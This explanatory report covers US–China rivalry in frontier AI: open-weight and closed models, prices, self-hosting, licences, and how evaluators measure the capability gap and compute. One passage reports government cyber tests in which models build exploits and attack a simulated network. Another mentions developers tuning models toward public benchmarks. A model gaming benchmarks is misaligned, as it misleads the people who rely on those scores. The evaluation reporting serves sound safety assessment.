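# US–China competition in frontier AI and its effect on global innovation

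## Who is competing, and what is an open-weight model?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Nearly all are large language models, programs that take in text, and often images or video, and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. The companies compete on quality and price, but they distribute their models differently. Most leading American models are closed models, which stay on the developer's computers while customers send requests over the internet. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight models, which means that the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values it has learned, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, point out how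 well this split suits President Xi Jinping, who has promised the world AI as an "international public good", though they do not assume that geopolitics produced it.

### The developers

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its current pair of models on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it because only Fable has the strong safeguards against misuse in those fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's competing model is Gemini 4 Carbon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs the same evaluations on many models, gave Fable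 65 points, Astra 62 and Gemini 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

For years, Llama models from Meta, which owns Facebook, were the best-known open-weight models. Meta then turned to closed models with Muse Spark, according to a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026).

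Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models, is the largest of the well-known Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* also reports that the company had a five-hour outage that week, which some experts attributed to a shortage of computing resources. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October and published the weights in early November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Its GLM-5.3 is covered in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on how far such models trail closed ones. M3, made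 by the start-up MiniMax, was among the five models that handled the most text on one large marketplace in June 2026.

Established technology companies, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, also develop open models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, so the field does not depend on any single firm.

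Both Chinese and American companies make open-weight and closed models. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched without open weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), though the company will publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. Among American companies, OpenAI has an open-weight line called gpt-oss, Google has Gemma, and the chipmaker Nvidia has Nemotron. However, RedMonk finds that the largest and most capable open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, with a handful of American exceptions.

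### Renting a model, then downloading one

A company encounters most of this subject's vocabulary as soon as it tries to use one of these models. For example, an insurer might want software to read claim letters and draft replies.

A developer first has to train the model. A computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Later stages use worked answers and tasks with checkable results. The weights, also called parameters, number in the billions or trillions, and adjusting them takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The insurer could not afford to train a model like this and does not need to.

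The insurer's software instead sends each letter to a rented closed model through an API, a connection for passing requests to a model that someone else runs. The developer charges by the token, with a higher price for text coming out than for text going in. If the insurer sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back, the bill at list prices varies a good deal.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million tokens, in / out | Monthly bill | Source of price |
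|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | Mynavi News |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | Mynavi News |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | Metro Libre |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed | $1.50 / $4.50 | $2,400 | Stan |

The cheapest model here is closed, and the open one costs the same as OpenAI's everyday model. Chinese models tend to cost less than the American flagships, but that is separate from whether they are open. The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price of each token, and some models use more tokens than others to finish the same task. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20 per cent, but the cost per task on Artificial Analysis's tests fell by 36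 per cent, from $6.24 to $4.00.

When the insurer rents a model, its customers' letters leave its own network, and the developer can raise prices or withdraw the model. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

So the insurer considers self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on computers that it owns or rents. It finds Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most downloadable models. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes at a lower precision of half a byte each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token passes through only part of the network,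 in this case about 104 billion weights. This reduces computation but not memory use, because different tokens need different parts of the network, so all the weights must stay in memory. Very few insurers have enough AI chips to run a model this large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, in which the recommended set-up for the earlier Kimi K3, which is the same size, was 64 or more chips.

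One of two ways around this is to rent the open model from a company other than its developer. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's price. A customer who distrusts Moonshot, or any server in China, can therefore use the model without sending Moonshot any data.

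The insurer's other option is to use a smaller model. Alibaba has published a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end chip. The insurer loses some quality this way. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below the top score. The insurer can recover some of that quality by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the insurer's own past letters and replies. A common technique called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes hours on a model of moderate size.

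A derivative is a new model made by adapting an existing one. One way to make a derivative is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In 2025, DeepSeek used step-by-step answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It is hard to assign a nationality to such derivatives, so anyone who counts "Chinese models" has to decide how to classify them.

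The insurer now keeps its letters in-house, and nobody can withdraw its copy of the model. It is also now responsible for the servers, security patches and legal compliance that the developer used to handle. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives this added work as the main reason many firms stay with closed models.

### Why open weights are not open source

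People often call these models "open source", and Chinese officials nearly always do, but most are less open than the term implies. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read a program's source code, change it and rebuild the program. A model's weights are closer to the finished program. Rebuilding a model requires the training code and the training data, or at least a full account of that data. Few developers release that much, though the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does so with its OLMo models. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report came with the information about data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

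The insurer can still run and adapt its model. But it cannot check what data the model was trained on, or whether that data was biased or under copyright. It also cannot produce the next version itself, so it depends on Alibaba to release one.

Licences also limit how models can be used, and their terms vary. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, with two conditions for big businesses. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Willison credits Moonshot for writing "open weight" and never "open source".

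### How the rivalry developed

In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which promoted open-source collaboration as a way to pool the country's talent, data and infrastructure. Two American events in late 2022 upset the plan's timetable. In October the US government imposed export controls (rules that require a government licence to send specified technology to foreign countries, companies or people) on the most powerful chips for training language models and on the equipment for making chips. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, and that many Chinese laboratories then built their first models on Meta's Llama. These laboratories therefore depended at first on an American open-weight model.

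DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and it came out four months after OpenAI announced the first such model. DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, and Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company in American history had before. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) credits R1 with setting off a revival of open releases across China, and by June 2025 even Baidu, whose chief executive had prominently defended closed models, was publishing weights.

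Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, and presented it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Xi gave the opening speech. Chip shares fell again, this time in South Korea as well as the United States. As in 2025, investors worried that a Chinese start-up with restricted access to advanced chips had come close to the American leaders for a fraction of the money.

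### Four claims in one

This history has given rise to a broad claim that Chinese open-weight models are reshaping innovation around the world. Meinhardt and colleagues write more cautiously that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in capability and adoption, and that their spread may alter which countries rely on which. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Statements like these contain at least four propositions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

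1. Chinese models are nearly as capable as the best American ones. The usual measure is the capability gap, the time between one group's best model reaching a level of performance and the other group's best model matching it. The engineer Sebastian Raschka's calculation, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), puts the best open model about three months behind on 3 December 2026.
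2. People and companies use them widely. This is a question about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Downloads, derivatives and marketplace traffic all give some indication, but no one can see what runs on private servers.
3. They change who invents things. An insurer that swaps one model for a cheaper one has saved money and invented nothing. Support for this proposition would have to come from products or research whose makers could not have managed with a closed model, or with an American open-weight one.
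4. They shift dependence between countries. Here one has to ask who could cut off or influence whom, and that turns on who owns the servers and chips and who will train the next version, as well as on who made the current model.

DeepSeek's R1 spread although it was not the best model for every purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute its appeal to its being free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough. Heavy use of a Chinese model does not necessarily make users dependent on a Chinese company. A hospital in Johannesburg that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to the company, but one that uses the same model through the cloud service that Huawei markets in South Africa relies on Huawei for access.

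## How far behind the best American models are the best Chinese ones?

Measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones, and much of that spread comes from the choice of tests. The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, which was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own results and about eight by the US government's. The two sets of scores come from different tests, so both can be right.

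### How a score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. An index combines several benchmarks into one number. Five points might represent a year's progress on one benchmark or index and two weeks' progress on another, so analysts measure the capability gap in time, counting from the date an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

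Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the three-month gap with the Progress Index, an Artificial Analysis scale for comparing models from different years. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. Neither model changed in between, but a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Measuring it on release day therefore makes the follower look closer than an average over many days would.

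The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on its own index, the ECI, and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch resampled the underlying benchmark results many times and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average gap was four months. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the same data gave six months.

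### Open against closed is not China against America

Raschka and Epoch both compare open models with closed ones. Their comparisons apply to China and the United States only as long as the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American.

The gap between Chinese and American models can differ from the gap between open-weight and closed ones. Customers could rent Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before anyone could download it, so it was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 as a Chinese model and 64 days behind as an open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed, so it counts only in the national comparison. If it were the best Chinese model, China would be closer to the United States than open models are to closed ones.

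The strongest American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best closed models. The United States is therefore about three months behind China in models that anyone can download.

### The government's measurement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, directly compares the two countries' models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, and committed to the suite before it had the results. Two of the benchmarks use tasks that are not public. One is a restricted set from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

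| Domain | Benchmark | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
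| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | CAISI's combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI did not get the bottom row by averaging the percentages. It used a method based on item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. That suits AI models, because older and newer ones have rarely sat all the same tests. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

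$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated these numbers from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, come to $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) spells out. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that gives

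$$10^{(1260 - 800)/400} = 10^{1.15} \approx 14$$

GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the range for that ratio is roughly 11 to 18. Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek's odds, though DeepSeek's own report treats the two models as equals.

The effect of a 14-fold difference in odds on the success rate depends on how often DeepSeek already succeeds. If DeepSeek solves a task 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek already solves it 96 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do only slightly better, which is one reason the mathematics scores are so similar. The 14-fold difference also applies to single tasks, not to whole benchmarks, which mix tasks that both models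 usually solve with tasks that neither can. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, the scores of 71 and 32 per cent differ by a factor of only about five in odds.

The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability level for all tasks, although the gap between models varies by task. In the table, DeepSeek equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but falls far behind it in cybersecurity, on PortBench and on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93 to GPT-5's 92 on one mathematics test but 40 to GPT-5's 73.5 on a set of hacking challenges.

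CAISI's headline estimate is a gap of about eight months, based on matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and found it level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. For cybersecurity alone, the gap was closer to four months, because the closest match was Opus 4.6 from February.

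In that assessment, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions may refuse some of the same tasks, so the results reflect what the developers have more closely than what their customers can use.

### What the first Kimi K3 tests found

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published preliminary results on the model's ability to attack computer systems (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it on an average of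 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that had no defenders and took 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so it can attack a small, badly defended network without help once someone has given it access.

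These results do not show how many months behind the Chinese models are, and the institutes gave no such figure. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores used several tests, so its confidence interval is wider. The data support little more than a ranking, with Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the American leaders.

### Smaller gaps on the commercial index

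Chinese models look much closer on Artificial Analysis's better-known scale, the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used that index and found that the best open model's lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind.

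Kimi K3 set off a similar disagreement. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5 had come out about five weeks earlier, so by that ranking the lag was a matter of weeks. Using the same firm's Progress Index, Raschka puts the lag at 95 days when the weights were released. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, partly because Moonshot had reported every score at maximum effort, which uses many more tokens than the American models typically use on similar tests.

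According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's September report used a different method, based on data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of task, in human working hours, that they complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates held, open models would be ahead within about fifteen months, but a small error in either rate would change that date considerably. Mozilla is also an advocate for open models. Its estimate applies to very large open models; the best one that fitted on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Intelligence Index.

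### The quarrel over tests that outsiders cannot run

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap drew objections within days. The fullest list is in takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian article that says experts doubt the American government's claim. It argues that nobody can reproduce the evaluation because two of the nine benchmarks are closed, and that the gap is widest on those two. It also objects that a cost filter left one small American model as the only comparison.

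The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because outsiders have to trust CAISI about PortBench. It is also reasonable to question a government agency that finds its own country in the lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI may have one, but it is not obvious whether that would lead it to overstate or understate the gap, since a narrow gap is at least as useful as a wide one to an official who wants tighter controls on China.

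The other objections are weaker. The article calls CTF-Archive-Diamond a closed test, but CAISI lists it as public. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on that test, its largest deficit, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation for the gap. The cost filter affected only CAISI's separate price comparison, not the capability scores.

Defenders of private tests answer that developers can train for public ones without cheating. Test questions circulate online and end up in training data, and a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe this as easy. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, yet they preferred Fable for daily work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) makes the milder charge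 that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American developers do, because investors and users want to hear that they are keeping up.

If that is right, Chinese models should trail American models by more on private tests than on public ones, and they do. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models hardly changed the recent results. Epoch AI also warns that its four-month figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones do.

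Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions away from Chinese servers often run open models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek on hardware it controlled and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It is harder to keep questions private when testing a closed model, because they have to be sent to the service that runs it. ARC-AGI-2's restricted set is only "semi-private" because outside parties may have seen its tasks. American developers may have learned from such exposure, which would make these tests overstate their lead, but this is unproven.

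On balance, the private test results deserve more weight in predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar work. For routine jobs that resemble the public tests, such as fixing a bug in a well-known kind of software, the smaller gap on those tests is probably more relevant.

### Cyber ability

Governments have measured hacking more carefully than any other skill, and the estimates of the gap are close together. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also says its tests probably underrate open models slightly, because it did not tune the models for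 them.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seemed closer still when it launched in August. Z.ai thought it was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were closing in on the American frontier. But in October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its launch gives around February 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded.

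Epoch found a similar lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates are based on release dates, but developers finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to launch it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the public waited 114 days for Fable 5, the version for general use.

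Chinese developers hold finished models back too, so what matters is the difference between the two delays:

$$\text{lead in development} = \text{measured lag} + \text{American delay} - \text{Chinese delay}$$

Suppose the American developer held its model for 114 days before release and the Chinese developer held its model for 30, a number chosen only for illustration. Raschka's 93-day gap then becomes 177 days, or nearly six months. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so no one can give a firm number for the gap between the laboratories. The delays matter to a government that wants to know which country will first have some dangerous or valuable ability, but not to a company choosing a model, because it can only use what has been released.

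### Is the gap widening?

| Published | Measured by | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | China and US, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | China and US, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
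| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed, length of task | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open and closed, Progress Index | 3 |

The last column doesn't show a trend, because the tests change from row to row. Following one evaluator at a time is safer, but their results still conflict. Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four, but only from about 7 points to 8, and the 90 per cent interval around the later figure is 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, but the next Chinese model it tested was closer to the American ones. AISI's cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has narrowed since. The comparison across 17 benchmarks instead found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public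 and private tests.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap repeatedly opens and closes rather than following a single trend line. In their account, an American laboratory pulls ahead with a new kind of model, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next advance. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which many people regard as the start of the current era of AI agents, and six months to match GPT-5.2. The firm says the time halves with each era, which fits the figure for Opus 4.5 better than the one for GPT-5.2. The cycle explains why observers who look a few months apart reach opposite conclusions.

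When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October 2026, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58. Five weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the new Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi at 47. Kimi's deficit had grown from three points to 18, partly because Anthropic had released a better model. But Kimi's own score had dropped eight points, although the model was the same, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Raschka avoided this problem by using the Progress Index, on which Kimi's lag grew by only the 29 days that had passed.

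Ahmed expects the gap to widen, perhaps to nine months, as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Interconnects also expects the closed American laboratories to pull ahead, but because they can train on the problems that paying customers bring to their coding agents every day. It calls it surprising that their lead had not grown by mid-2026, given their much greater computing power.

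## How do Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips?

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, although the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. They design models that need less computation, rent chips in other countries, and learn from American models and research, sometimes in ways that American companies forbid. The design work is the best documented, because the developers publish it.

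### How much compute each side has

Because AI chips vary widely in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, multiples of the processing power of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI also counted compute by owner and found that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

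| Epoch AI's estimate | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million | Huawei: 880,000 |
| One large data centre, in H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: about 1.2 million | Horinger: 81,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese factories make so little of this memory that Huawei has relied on stockpiles of foreign memory and on smuggling. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through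 2028.

The data-centre figures come partly from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. The August figure is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. This implies that Colossus 2 has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, the figure given in the table.

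Epoch estimates that smugglers added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China's chip supply through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, which would put the total near two million.

None of this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules have generally allowed. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times) reports that Tencent is leasing 100,000 chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, that lease would provide more computing power than everything running at Horinger. ByteDance has arranged access to 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Kimi K3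 came out, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using more of them remotely through a party in Thailand.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Adding the low estimate to the compute China has at home increases its total by about a third, while adding the high estimate multiplies it more than fivefold. The seven-to-one American advantage is therefore certain only for chips located in each country. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 will soon restrict the renting.

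National totals are also only a rough guide to how much compute individual developers have. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to things other than frontier AI, so the ratio of Anthropic's compute to Moonshot's, for example, could be quite different from the ratio of US to Chinese compute.

### Using 3 per cent of a model at a time

The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which nearly all the leading Chinese open models share. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. Each weight requires about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would need about 3.2 trillion operations per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them per token, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It therefore needs about 98 billion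 operations per token, roughly 3 per cent as many as the dense model.

A language model has dozens of layers. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts. A router scores every expert for the current token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

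Suppose a layer has four experts, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the router keeps two. It divides each of the two scores by their sum, 1.5, to get weightings of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer's output is then

$$y = 0.6\,E_1(x) + 0.4\,E_2(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the set of numbers that represents the token and $E_1(x)$ is what the first expert computes from it. The last term is a shared expert, which processes every token. The third and fourth experts do no work this time, though the next token may go to them. The experts aren't specialists in law or chemistry that somebody designed. Training the router and the experts together produces whatever division of labour lowers the error.

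If the router sends too much work to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek corrects for this during training by lowering the scores of busy experts when the router chooses.

The 33-fold saving overstates the benefit, since a dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would probably be better than V4 Pro. Comparing models of similar quality is fairer. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, about a third as many as V3.2, and in DeepSeek's own evaluations the basic version of Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks. The newer model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses 8 billion weights per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing the answer.

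### Cheaper attention and smaller numbers

Attention requires a lot of computation when texts are long. The model keeps an entry for each token in a working memory called the KV cache and compares every new token with all the earlier entries. The total number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length. Reading a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, takes about 500 billion comparisons in each layer that compares every token with all the earlier ones.

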